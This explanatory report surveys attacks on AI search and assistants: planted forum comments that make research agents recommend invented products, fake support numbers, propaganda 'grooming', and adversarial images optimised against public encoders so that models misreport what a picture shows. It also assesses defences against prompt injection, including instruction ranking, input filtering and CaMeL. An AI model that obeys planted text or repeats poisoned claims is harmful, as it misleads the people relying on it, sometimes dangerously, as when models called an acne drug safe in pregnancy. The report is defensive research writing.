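The researchers studied deep-research agents, which answer a question with a long report and a list of citations. Such an agent breaks the question into parts, writes search queries for each, reads the results, and searches again. The researchers ran three open systems. STORM researches the question from three perspectives over three rounds and collects about 28 pages per question. Co-STORM runs a discussion between several agents and collects 12 or 13 pages, while OmniThink builds a mind map and collects about 6. The queries change from run to run, so nobody knows them in advance.

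All that searching ought to make an agent hard to target. But on subjects where people want to hear from other people, such as cancelling a contract or choosing a dating app, differently worded searches kept returning the same Reddit threads and YouTube videos. Anyone can add text to pages like these. The researchers measure the overlap for a page and a set of questions on one topic:

recurrence = (questions for which the agent retrieved the page) ÷ (all questions in the set)

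OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so the video has a recurrence of 1. A page retrieved for only one of the 11 would have a recurrence of 0.09.

The full test used 176 questions on 11 topics, many of them rewordings of the same few questions. Sites with user-written content, including Wikipedia, supplied 17 to 23 percent of the pages the three systems retrieved, and more than half of that share came from Reddit. For each system, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-written page that came up for two or more questions. The researchers picked topics where community advice is common and manipulation could be profitable, so these figures don't describe questions in general. Almost no user-written pages recurred for weight-loss supplements, perhaps because health authorities' websites dominate the results.

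### From exposure to mention

The researchers put their own software between each agent and its search tool, rather than posting anything on the real web. When a search returned a page they had chosen, the software added a short text to that page. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the reports.

In one run, someone asks Co-STORM for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin. The search returns a thread from a local food forum, to which the software has added one sentence praising Sol Azteca, a restaurant that doesn't exist. The report still recommends real places such as Matt's El Rancho, but it also calls Sol Azteca "highly recommended" and links to the thread. The planted sentence was one anonymous person's advice, but the report doesn't say who recommends the restaurant, so a reader would probably assume that many people do.

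The study counts three events separately. Exposure means that the search returned the page and the altered text reached the agent. Citation means that the report links to the page, and mention means that it names the invented restaurant or product. No report mentioned one without exposure, so

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure]

With one altered page per topic, Co-STORM was exposed in 60.6 percent of runs and named the invented thing in 30.7 percent. Dividing the second figure by the first gives about 51 percent, the chance of a mention once the text has reached the agent. These are the results for all three systems, in percent:

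| System | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 34.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |

The paper's abstract describes the planted content as "cited in 38-51% of the generated reports", but that range is from the last column, which counts mentions rather than citations, and only in runs where the altered text got through. Among all reports, 22 to 37 percent named the invented thing and 34 to 61 percent cited the altered page.

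Even those lower figures may overstate an attacker's success. Reddit blocks simple programs from opening its pages, so the agents saw only the search engine's extract of about 25 words, and the researchers added roughly 13 words to that extract. A real attacker can write a comment but can't choose which words the search engine shows. A second experiment avoids this problem by giving the agents whole threads, with about 130 words of planted text at the very end. With three altered threads per topic, 18 to 31 percent of all reports named the invented thing, although the planted text was at most 4 percent of what the agents retrieved. This result seems the better guide to what an attacker could expect from these systems.

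The researchers also chose their target pages from logs of the agents' searches. Anyone can do that with an open system, but an outsider can't see a commercial agent's searches. A page that keeps appearing in search results one week may not do so the next. The vacuum cleaner video should have been a perfect target for OmniThink, but the attack results show no exposures on that topic. Search results may have changed between the logged searches and the attack, but the study didn't measure how stable they are.

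The topic also mattered. STORM named an invented roadside assistance company in every run that included the planted text, but never named an invented cryptocurrency. The researchers suspect that models are more cautious about an unknown currency than an unknown towing service. An invented restaurant also has no bad reviews, while the heater company's planted text would appear in the same search results as recall notices. The study didn't test a claim that other pages contradict.

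In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Triedman says one reason so little text is enough is that many of these systems treat a close match with the question's wording as a substitute for accuracy. Zhang adds that they give a random Reddit comment almost the same weight as a government website.

After a draft of the study became public, moderators of forums about medical supplements said that people were already trying this on their forums. The researchers then adapted 460 questions from such forums, mostly about substances that US regulators haven't approved, and tested whether Co-STORM would recommend a made-up compound. The planted text reached the agent 99 times, and 46 of the 460 reports (10 percent) named the compound. Once exposed to the text, Co-STORM was about as easy to fool as before, but the overall rate was lower because the questions were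 more varied and the altered page came up less often.

The researchers couldn't measure how well the attack would work against commercial agents. Those agents' searches run on the companies' own servers, where the researchers couldn't intercept them, and the researchers considered it unethical to post false material on the live web. They could only count the agents' citations on the same 176 questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research, in a preview version from December 2025, took 12.1 percent of its citations from user-written sites and cited one video about cancelling an internet contract 19 times. OpenAI's equivalent, running on o4-mini, cited such sites three times in 176 reports. It may avoid them or read them without citing them.

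404 Media describes a forum thread in which an apparently ordinary user posted screenshots from a health app and asked for advice about their cholesterol. After people replied, the user edited the first post to add a link to the app. The moderator, who believes the app's makers were behind the thread, deleted it. The forum had already banned discussion of peptides because sellers were flooding it with fake posts.

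### False support numbers

Scammers have long put fake customer-service numbers where Google users will find them, according to Gizmodo, and they now target AI systems too. On December 8, 2025, the security company Aurascape (2025) announced what it believed was the first real campaign of this kind. The scammers had placed fake airline support numbers on hacked government and university websites, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews, so that AI systems would recommend them as official.

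By the following September, three Israeli researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, had found active attacks using the names of 374 brands, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). The scammers mostly pose as airlines such as Delta and Lufthansa, travel platforms, and banks including Chase. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may get the number of a professional-sounding call centre that offers to do it for far more than the official price. Thousands of new posts appear every day, and when a website deletes one, archived copies can still supply the number.

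The count of 374 measures how many brands the scammers imitate, not how often a chatbot gives out a false phone number or how many people have called one. The researchers also built a system to detect these attacks, so they have some interest in the problem looking large.

Google told the researchers that misleading AI answers were out of scope for its programme that pays for reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed their report as not reproducible, since a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Reproducibility is a poor test for this kind of attack. If the scammers' number appears in 2 percent of answers, an engineer who tries the question ten times has an 82 percent chance of never seeing it, but about 2,000 of every 100,000 customers who ask will get it. Most of the imitated companies that replied said the matter wasn't their responsibility either, because nobody had broken into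 their systems.

Fake phone numbers work unusually well as planted material for an assistant to repeat. Marta might doubt that a heater is the safest in its class, but she has no idea what Lufthansa's number should be. She is also about to call the number when she asks for it.

### Paid recommendations in China

The false DeepSeek partnerships of February 2025, described earlier, showed that Chinese chatbots would sometimes repeat online rumours. But when Caixin asked DeepSeek's chatbot about particular companies on February 21, it fairly consistently answered that such information had to come from official announcements, news reports or the companies themselves.

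A year later, on March 15, 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV devoted part of its annual consumer-rights programme to people who manipulate chatbots. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* describes how a chatbot had been recommending a nonexistent smart wristband called Apollo 9, which supposedly had "black hole-level battery life" and sensors based on quantum entanglement. These claims came from marketing text that someone had published so that chatbots would pick it up. Some users still got the recommendation the day after the broadcast, though most chatbots soon began to describe the product as fake.

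Businesses pay for generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing material so that AI systems will find and use it. Much of this is ordinary marketing. But one boiler manufacturer in Qingdao bought a six-month package from a GEO firm, which used AI to write articles on the subject and posted them through thousands of accounts. While the package ran, AI assistants put the company at the top when people asked them to recommend a boiler brand. The market research firm iiMedia put the Chinese GEO industry, including legitimate work, at almost 35 billion yuan (about 5.1 billion dollars) in 2025, 67 percent more than the year before.

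If the boilers are good, a customer who follows the recommendation hasn't been told anything false about them, but has still mistaken an advertisement for independent advice. This is why Xie Yongjiang, a law professor in Beijing, calls the practice "stealth advertising". The wristband is different because honest sources had nothing to report about it. Qing Xiao, who studies AI at Carnegie Mellon University, says niche topics are the easiest to manipulate because the AI has so little other information to use. A dispute about Russian propaganda centres on the same point.

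### Pravda and the chatbots

In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The network, now usually called Pravda, published over 3.6 million articles that year. In March 2025 NewsGuard concluded in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network's purpose was to influence chatbots rather than human readers, a practice now called LLM grooming. NewsGuard had asked ten leading chatbots about false claims from the network. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, they repeated the claims in 33.5 percent of answers, debunked them in 48.2 percent, and were inconclusive in the rest.

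Grooming could work in two ways. A developer might train a model on Pravda's articles, so that the model repeats them without searching, or an assistant might find the articles when it searches. TildeOpen's developers were worried enough about the first possibility to filter the Pravda network's sites out of their training data.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, disputes NewsGuard's conclusion. The study put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on April 22, 2025, repeatedly and from two countries. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent cited a Pravda site. All 34 answers citing Pravda came from prompts about obscure details, and none from prompts about well-known claims that the press had debunked. The study therefore blames data voids, topics on which reputable sources have published little.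 It also faults NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts and for counting claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation.

But the two explanations can both be true, because grooming is a theory about why the articles exist, while data voids explain when a chatbot uses them. A propagandist who understood chatbots would write about subjects that nobody else covers. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, notes that hostile states may already be targeting voids, and the *Misinformation Review* study acknowledges that someone can create a void artificially. The more useful disagreement is over how much of this material an ordinary user will see.

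Later audits reached very different results, mainly because they tested different questions. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covered only topics with little or no mainstream coverage. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Mistral Large sometimes answered yes, sometimes warned that the claim was unverified, and once found no evidence for it. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from a sanctioned Russian foundation, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers.

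| Audit | Questions about | What it counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, 2025 | False claims from Pravda | Repeated the claim | 33.5% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, 2025 | Kremlin-linked claims, known and obscure | Supported the claim | 5% |
| Demos, in InternetUA, 2026 | Claims from one sanctioned foundation | Supported or amplified the claim | About 17% |
| GDI, 2026 | Topics with little mainstream coverage | Repeated the claim, even with a warning | About 70% |
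| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Narratives the Kremlin is promoting | Agreed with the narrative | Under 10% |

GDI's figure is much lower if it counts only claims presented as true. Claude Sonnet 5 presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral Large did so in 48 percent, or about 20 and 34 percent of all their answers on contested claims. Those rates are still well above what Greene and Shapiro found, as one would expect if voids matter. Greene and Shapiro's rate was even lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine, so the typical user's risk of a chatbot presenting Kremlin claims as fact is probably low.

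However, one large study provides evidence against the data-void theory. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, analyzed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 percent cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. The covert Pravda network made up only 1 percent of these citations, and most of the others were to open Russian state media and institutions. The citations also did not become more frequent as the election approached, which might have happened if someone had been running a campaign.

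The language of the question seems to matter more to what Latvia's Russian speakers were shown than a secret network or a lack of information, neither of which accounts for most of it. A subject can be well covered in Latvian and English while a search in Russian mostly finds Moscow's version. A defender of the data-void theory could call that a void in one language, but filling it would take good reporting in Russian, and possibly a search system that looks beyond the user's language. The answers were generally factual, so a citation of state media doesn't necessarily mean a claim is false. The researchers work for a NATO centre on strategic communications, which has its own reasons for watching Russia, but their figures make Pravda look less important than NewsGuard had suggested.

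### Whether a citation gives the source away

Authority laundering hides where a claim came from, but a link to the source should show it. If Marta's assistant cites the parents' forum, she can open the thread and see that the praise for the heater comes from a stranger with no other posts.

Sometimes an assistant's answer has no link to open. Wack and Warren found that fewer than a third of Grok's fact-checks named a source or gave a link. GDI noticed that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so its researchers had to work out from the text of the answers where the claims came from. Marta also leaves out the link if she copies only the assistant's words into the parents' group chat.

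Many people don't click through to the sources anyway. According to GDI, 60 percent of searches end without a click, and Globes cites unnamed studies in which 92 percent of users accept AI answers without checking them. Neither number directly measures how often people open an assistant's citations. The first covers searches in general, including those, such as weather queries, where people may not need to click. The second is hard to assess without knowing who asked what. Still, the numbers suggest that much of an attacker's audience will never see the source.

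Readers who open the cited link may still be misled. Anyone who followed the citation for Sol Azteca would reach a genuine forum where people in Austin discuss food and find a comment recommending the restaurant, so the claim would look confirmed. The citation for a false support number may point to a university or government website, which is more reassuring than no citation. Lasker told Globes that people find such a number entirely trustworthy when several sources back it up, and the scammers post it in several places.

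Propaganda sites are easier to recognize, at least for someone who knows their names, but Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that the assistants rarely identified sources as state-affiliated. In the *Misinformation Review* study, 30 answers cited Pravda without endorsing its claims, but only one called the site a source of disinformation. About a third presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that chatbots did not disclose the network's Russian links even when their own sources included reports that proved them. Wikipedia articles had also cited Pravda, so a reader who followed a chatbot's link to Wikipedia could still have to follow another citation to reach the original source.

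A few words about the source in the answer itself would probably help readers more than a link. Asked about Volnoye, Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the claim to Russia's Ministry of Defence and added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry. Readers can discount that claim without clicking a link, much as Marta would have discounted the heater company's advertising. But an assistant can only name an interested party it can identify. The ministry wanted credit for its announcement, whereas when a company posts as a satisfied parent, the assistant can attribute the claim only to a parent.

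## Images that the assistant sees differently from people

If Marta follows her assistant's citation to a forum post, she reads the same words the assistant read and can judge them for herself. Looking at a picture is a less reliable check, even though it is often right there in the conversation, because whoever supplies it can adjust its colours so slightly that people notice nothing odd while the model identifies it as something else. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial image. In the classic demonstration, a program labels a photo of a panda as a gibbon, and critics reasonably asked who would ever be harmed by that. Zhang and colleagues, whose May 2026 paper introduced the term authority laundering, answer that harm becomes likely once people rely on what a model tells them about a picture.

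### How to steer a picture

A model that handles pictures passes each one through an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The model's answer depends on the embedding, and pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. CLIP, a family of encoders that anyone can download, was trained on pictures paired with captions, so it can also compute embeddings for phrases and compare them with those of pictures. An attacker can therefore alter a photo to bring its embedding closer to that of another picture or of a phrase such as "fake news".

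The attacker picks a source image, which people will see, and a target, which the model should perceive. Every pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. Zhang and colleagues usually let each value change by at most 8, so a red value of 120 could end up between 112 and 128. A shift that small is hard to spot. But an encoder that takes pictures 224 pixels square receives about 150,000 colour values. When software chooses the direction of every change, the small shifts can add up to a very different embedding.

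Among all the pictures that stay within the limit, the software looks for the one whose embedding is closest to the target's, according to several public encoders at once:

maximise over x: Σ sim(f(x), f(t)), subject to |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here s is the source, t is the target, x is the altered picture, and i runs over the colour values. Each f is one public encoder, and the sum covers all of them. The cosine similarity, sim, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The limit ε, often called the budget, is 8 in the example above. The software works out whether raising or lowering each colour value would help, changes them all slightly, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues chose a basic technique from 2016 to find out how much an attacker could do without inventing anything.

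### Why it works on closed models

An attacker can't look inside ChatGPT or Grok, so the software has to do its calculations on public encoders. The resulting images often work on closed models anyway. In an experiment that suggests why, Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and steered it towards a phrase about Elon Musk smoking. A figure resembling Musk with a cigarette became visible, along with fragments of the words. The software had apparently added faint features of the target to the noise, and any model that recognises Musk might pick those up. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that such changes can also affect people's perception, which fits this explanation.

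Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, gave the same 1,000 pictures to two public CLIP encoders and two open assistant models, then measured how similarly the encoders arranged the pictures relative to one another. The later layers, which represent what a picture shows, were similar enough across models for an attacker to target. Nobody outside the companies can make this measurement on a closed model, so the evidence for similarity in those models is that the attacks work on them.

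Images altered to fool public encoders don't always fool a closed model, because encoders can attend to different parts of the same picture. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) shows this for ten encoders. If the public encoders attend to a bird's beak and the closed model attends to its wings, changes concentrated on the beak may not work.

### What the attacker controls

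Zhang and colleagues separate planning an attack from altering the pixels by imagining a "perception oracle", an attacker who can show people one picture (the source) and the model any other (the target). In some settings the attacker also writes the question. The model answers honestly about the target, so the attacker must find a source, a target and a question for which that answer misleads anyone who sees the source.

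Suppose an attacker wants Grok to spread a rumour that Elon Musk has died. The attacker uses an image that people see as a headline about a famous billionaire's death, but that Grok sees as a photo of Musk. If somebody asks Grok who died today, the attack fails because Grok can look up the news, find no report of Musk's death, and reject the rumour. Making Grok see a different picture wouldn't help, since no picture makes "Elon Musk died today" an honest answer for a model that can check.

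But if the attacker asks "who is it?", Grok correctly answers that the picture shows Elon Musk. Anyone reading that answer under the headline will think Grok has named the dead billionaire. The claim of a death comes only from the headline, so checking the news wouldn't necessarily expose anything false in Grok's answer.

The oracle also sets an upper limit, because no adversarial image can get an answer that an attacker with perfect control over perception can't. The headline example shows how much the attack depends on who writes the question. On X, attackers can post the picture and question the bot themselves, but in a private chat like Marta's, they have to guess what she will ask.

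### Honest answers about the wrong picture

Training a model to be honest affects how it reports what it perceives. If the encoder produces the embedding of an edible mushroom when the photo shows a poisonous one, the honest answer is "edible", and a more honest model will give that answer more reliably. The picture also contains no instructions that the model could refuse.

Other image attacks use instructions. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes pictures that look harmless at full size but reveal a written command when software shrinks them for the model. The technique worked on several Google products, including Gemini's web interface. Here too, the user and the model see different pictures, but the attack works only if the model follows the command. Zhang and colleagues note that images optimised to make one model misbehave work unreliably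 on other models, whereas images that only cause misrecognition work on them consistently.

Some behaviors that models learn in training happen to protect people from being misidentified in altered images. Zhang and colleagues altered a screenshot of an article about a drug-dealing arrest so that models would perceive Musk, then asked who the article was about. Grok 4.2 and Qwen 3.6 Plus named Musk in all five attempts, while GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify anyone. But GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 named Musk every time when the researchers did the same to a New York Times report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, even though the article names Ahn. The researchers suspect that the subject of the first article prompted the refusals.

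### Famous photographs called fake

For their first set of measurements, Zhang and colleagues took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They steered each photograph towards the phrase "fake news" and asked six models whether it was authentic, five times per photograph, for a total of 40 answers per model. They counted an attack as a success if the model called the event fake.

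A second test used photos of ten celebrities and politicians. The researchers altered each person's photo to resemble each of the other nine, which gave 90 pairings, and asked four models who was in the picture. They left out GPT and Claude because both refuse such requests.

| Model (early 2026) | Called the event fake | Named the attacker's chosen person | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|
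| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |

According to the paper, most attempts fooled every model except Claude, but Qwen was fooled in only 19 of 40 answers (47.5 percent). The 100 percent figure is for a Google model that generates and edits images, so it may not apply to the Gemini that answers most people's questions.

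Some of the "fake" verdicts may be a reaction to visible noise in the altered images and have little to do with the phrase "fake news". ChatGPT said of the moon landing picture that "this image appears altered / synthetic rather than an authentic photo", and the picture had in fact been altered. In a separate test, the researchers showed models an original picture beside its altered version, and the models could tell from the visible noise which one had been manipulated. Researchers could test this explanation by altering the same photographs just as much towards a neutral phrase, such as "a photograph", and asking again. A reader who sees an assistant call the moon landing fake is misled in either case, but if noise alone is enough, the attack is even easier than the paper suggests.

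The identity test doesn't have this problem, because noise alone wouldn't make a model name the particular person the attacker chose. Its results also show that it is much easier to stop a model from recognising someone than to make it see them as a chosen person. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to name the real person in 84.4 percent of pairings but named the chosen one in only 22.2 percent, or 20 of 90. Same-gender pairings worked better, but the test used only ten people, so this is weak evidence. When the researchers lowered the limit on colour changes from 8 to 4, targeted success fell almost to zero for every model.

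### Medicines and watches

Roaccutane is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of it to resemble Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women, and asked six models whether it was safe to take during pregnancy. Five of them, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, said it was safe in all five attempts. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. In similar single examples, Grok said that a death cap, one of the world's most poisonous mushrooms, was safe to eat, and it gave a recipe for pufferfish.

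These answers could kill someone, but the attacker has to supply the picture. A woman who photographs the box in her own bathroom is safe from this attack because nobody has altered her photo. The danger is greater when people ask about pictures posted by strangers. In the mushroom example, one user posts the altered photo with a recommendation to go foraging, and another asks Grok to confirm it.

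Shopping suits the attack better because sellers always supply the pictures of their own products. In one test, all the models recommended a $440 Casio G-Shock over a $50 watch. After the researchers altered the cheaper watch's picture to look like a Rolex to the models, all of them recommended that watch instead. The researchers also gave ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, a screenshot of Amazon search results with one product's picture replaced by an altered photo of a candy watch. Atlas recommended that product as "more premium" than the others. A seller could also use the attack to harm a competitor. When the researchers altered a picture of an Apple Watch to look like a candy watch to the models, with the alteration limited to only 4, most of the models switched to a Samsung.

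These cases were hand-picked, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work on ordinary listings. The models in the watch test also had little to go on except the pictures. If the heater company altered its product photo, it might win a comparison of three photos, but Marta's assistant could still find the recall notices by searching for the heater's name.

The same gap between what people and models perceive can also get forbidden pictures past content filters, which exploits compliance authority.

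### What gives the picture away

Even at a limit of 4 or 8, the changes can leave faint patterns in high-resolution pictures that an attentive viewer might notice. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure what share of viewers notice them. They argue that an attacker may need to fool only some people. That is true of a seller, but less true of a public post, where one suspicious reader can warn everyone else.

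Readable text in the picture is a bigger obstacle, because many models are good at reading. When the researchers altered only the photo in a news article, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, but failed again if the question directed the model to the text. For the medicine boxes, they had to raise the limit to 32, an eighth of the full colour range, and the models still often mentioned the real name on the box.

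Long answers can also expose the mismatch. Grok 4.2 was shown a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, altered to look like Roaccutane to the model. It warned that the drug could severely harm a baby, then discussed Roaccutane by name, which would probably puzzle a reader looking at a box of Tylenol. But when the question asked for a single sentence, Grok gave only the false warning. In another example, Grok recommended a worn-out pair of unbranded shoes for their "Air Jordan styling".

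Checking the same picture with another tool may not help. For example, Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk for an altered photo of Donald Trump. An assistant that runs a text search on the claim, as Grok could in the headline example, has a better chance of catching the problem.

Zhang and colleagues chose their sources and targets by hand, yet they describe their success rates as lower bounds. That description is fair for attackers who can use any picture that works, since they can test versions privately and post only the best one. It is less so for attackers who need a specific picture, such as the day's most widely shared news photo, to produce a specific answer.

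### Tests on later models

Two studies from autumn 2026 paired sources and targets at random instead of picking them by hand. Nie and colleagues asked models to describe 1,000 source photos. An attack succeeded if a language model judged the description close enough to a description of the target. With a limit of 16, twice the one Zhang and colleagues normally used, their new method had an average success rate of 77.1 percent across ten commercial models, compared with 36.2 percent for M-Attack, an earlier method. With a limit of 8, the new method averaged 47.7 percent on six of those models.

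Asking a model to think longer didn't reliably protect it. Attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded 64 percent of the time with no reasoning and 70 percent with high reasoning effort. Nie and colleagues found no consistent benefit for Claude Opus 4.8 either. The extra reasoning starts from the same mistaken perception, so it can build on the mistake.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy cover up parts of a picture, watch how a model's description changes, and concentrate their alterations on the parts that affect it most. On 100 random pairs, also with a limit of 16, they succeeded 97 percent of the time against GPT-5, 85 percent against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they skipped the search for those parts, success against Claude fell to 19 percent, while GPT-5 and Gemini were nearly as easy to fool as before.

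The percentages probably depend heavily on the set-up. Both studies ran M-Attack against a Claude 4.6 model with the same limit. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 9 percent success against Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Nie and colleagues report 42.8 percent against what they call "Claude 4.6", despite a stricter definition of success. So a lower number in one study than in another isn't good evidence that a company has fixed anything. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) compares models more fairly, because it used the same attack on two generations of OpenAI's small models. The attack succeeded about 69 percent of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, but 33 percent on GPT-5 Nano and 47 percent on GPT-5 Mini. The attack altered the captions as well as the pictures, so the improvement may not all be in how the models handle images.

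These studies also measure whether an image fools the assistant, which is easier than deceiving a person. If someone posts a photo of a bird and the assistant describes a street market, everyone can see that the answer is wrong. Authority laundering needs a wrong answer that still fits what people see, such as the name of a similar-looking mushroom. None of the later studies tested whether people believed the answers.

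### Outside the laboratory

There seem to be no known cases outside research of such images being used to exploit an assistant's credibility. Zhang and colleagues describe this as something that may happen in the future. They reported their findings to xAI on February 3, 2026, offered to wait two months before publishing, and received no response.

An attack of this kind could easily go unnoticed because the picture looks ordinary and assistants also misjudge pictures when no attacker is involved. Full Fact, for example, found models placing footage in the wrong country. Someone who saw Grok misidentify an altered photo would probably assume it was the same kind of error. Investigators who had a reason to suspect tampering could compare the photo with the original pixel by pixel, if they had the original file.

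Attackers may also have had little need for altered images so far. A few false sentences on a forum take less work, require no software, and can make a claim that no picture could convey, such as that a heater's cord has passed a safety test. Altering an image makes sense mainly when people will see the same picture as the model and the attacker needs them to notice nothing wrong.

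## Defences and what each one stops

Marta's assistant fetches the heater company's page, copies it into the context window, writes an answer and displays it. An operator can add a defence at each of these steps. Researchers have tested many such defences, but their tests mostly count leaked secrets or actions the user never asked for, such as an unwanted payment. Few tests count false answers, even though a false answer is enough for the heater company's attack to succeed.

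A defence's score also depends on whether the attacker can react to it. A static test runs a fixed list of attacks, while an adaptive attacker sees which attacks fail and tries others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the two on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Averaged over the defences it covered, the best static attack succeeded 21.7 percent of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8 percent.

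### Ranking instructions by source

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by where they come from. The system message comes first, then the developer's message, then the user's, and last the text that tools bring in, such as web pages and emails. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the rule as a shrinking set of acceptable responses. B₀ contains every possible response, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the i-th role, counting down from the top:

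Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets have a response in common; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

A model that follows this rule obeys a web page only if that doesn't conflict with a higher-priority instruction. The white paragraph is an awkward case because Marta asked which heater she can leave on, and the company's heater is a possible answer. Read literally, the paragraph doesn't conflict with her request. The operator can create a conflict by stating in the system message that the model must never follow instructions from web pages.

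Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts, using a second model that kept revising its attacks. The trained model resisted 100 percent of the planted instructions in OpenAI's own fixed set, up from 44 percent before training. The researchers also paid 127 remote workers to refine attacks by hand, with bounties for success. The workers beat the original model on 36.2 percent of tasks and still beat the trained one on 11.7 percent, or 7.1 percent when it also checked its own output for violations. Many of these tasks were things like getting the model to reveal a PIN, so the workers' results are better evidence about hostile prompts than about planted text. The training also lowered answer quality somewhat, with the model's answers beating those of OpenAI's older o1 in 66 percent of comparisons, down from 71 percent.

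Ranking instructions does little to stop the request for a heartfelt apology from Grok, because the request came from a user and broke no higher-ranked rule. An operator could add such a rule, for instance that any text written on request must open by mentioning the request. A model trained to rank instructions should then be harder to persuade to ignore that rule, and one type of task in the training set involves a required disclaimer.

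*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports Anthropic's published results for repeated attempts. Adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 during coding work succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the formula 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ would give 38 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred. The difference suggests some test scenarios were much harder to attack than others. Opus 4.5 dates from November 2025 and newer models may do better, but a website owner can retry an attack as often as they like by editing the page.

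### Marking and filtering what comes in

Changing what the model receives takes less work than changing the model. Spotlighting marks or encodes outside text so the model can recognise it, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office and banking tasks while reading planted instructions. The benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but an automated search that kept rewriting its attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against each defence.

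Injection filters are separate models, usually small, that scan incoming text and block whatever looks like an attack. The same search by Nasr and colleagues got past Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor more than 90 percent of the time, and past PIGuard 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a stricter filter would have blocked legitimate ones too. The search had plenty of computing power and access to the filters' confidence scores, which a real attacker would seldom see. But human contestants, who had less information, also got past every defence they faced.

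StruQ trains a model to treat a marked-off part of its input as data only. Its test covers what the model says rather than what it does, and checks whether an attacker can make the model print a chosen phrase in place of its answer. Nasr and colleagues managed this in every case they tried.

Injection filters are still useful against attackers who reuse templates. Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from just 54 templates, which a filter can easily learn to detect. But these filters won't catch a false review, because it contains no instructions.

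### Keeping outside text away from decisions

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, relies on how the system is built rather than on the model resisting malicious instructions. It builds on a design by Willison that splits the work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A quarantined model reads the web pages and emails but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software tags each value with its source and with who may read it, and applies the operator's policies whenever the program calls a tool.

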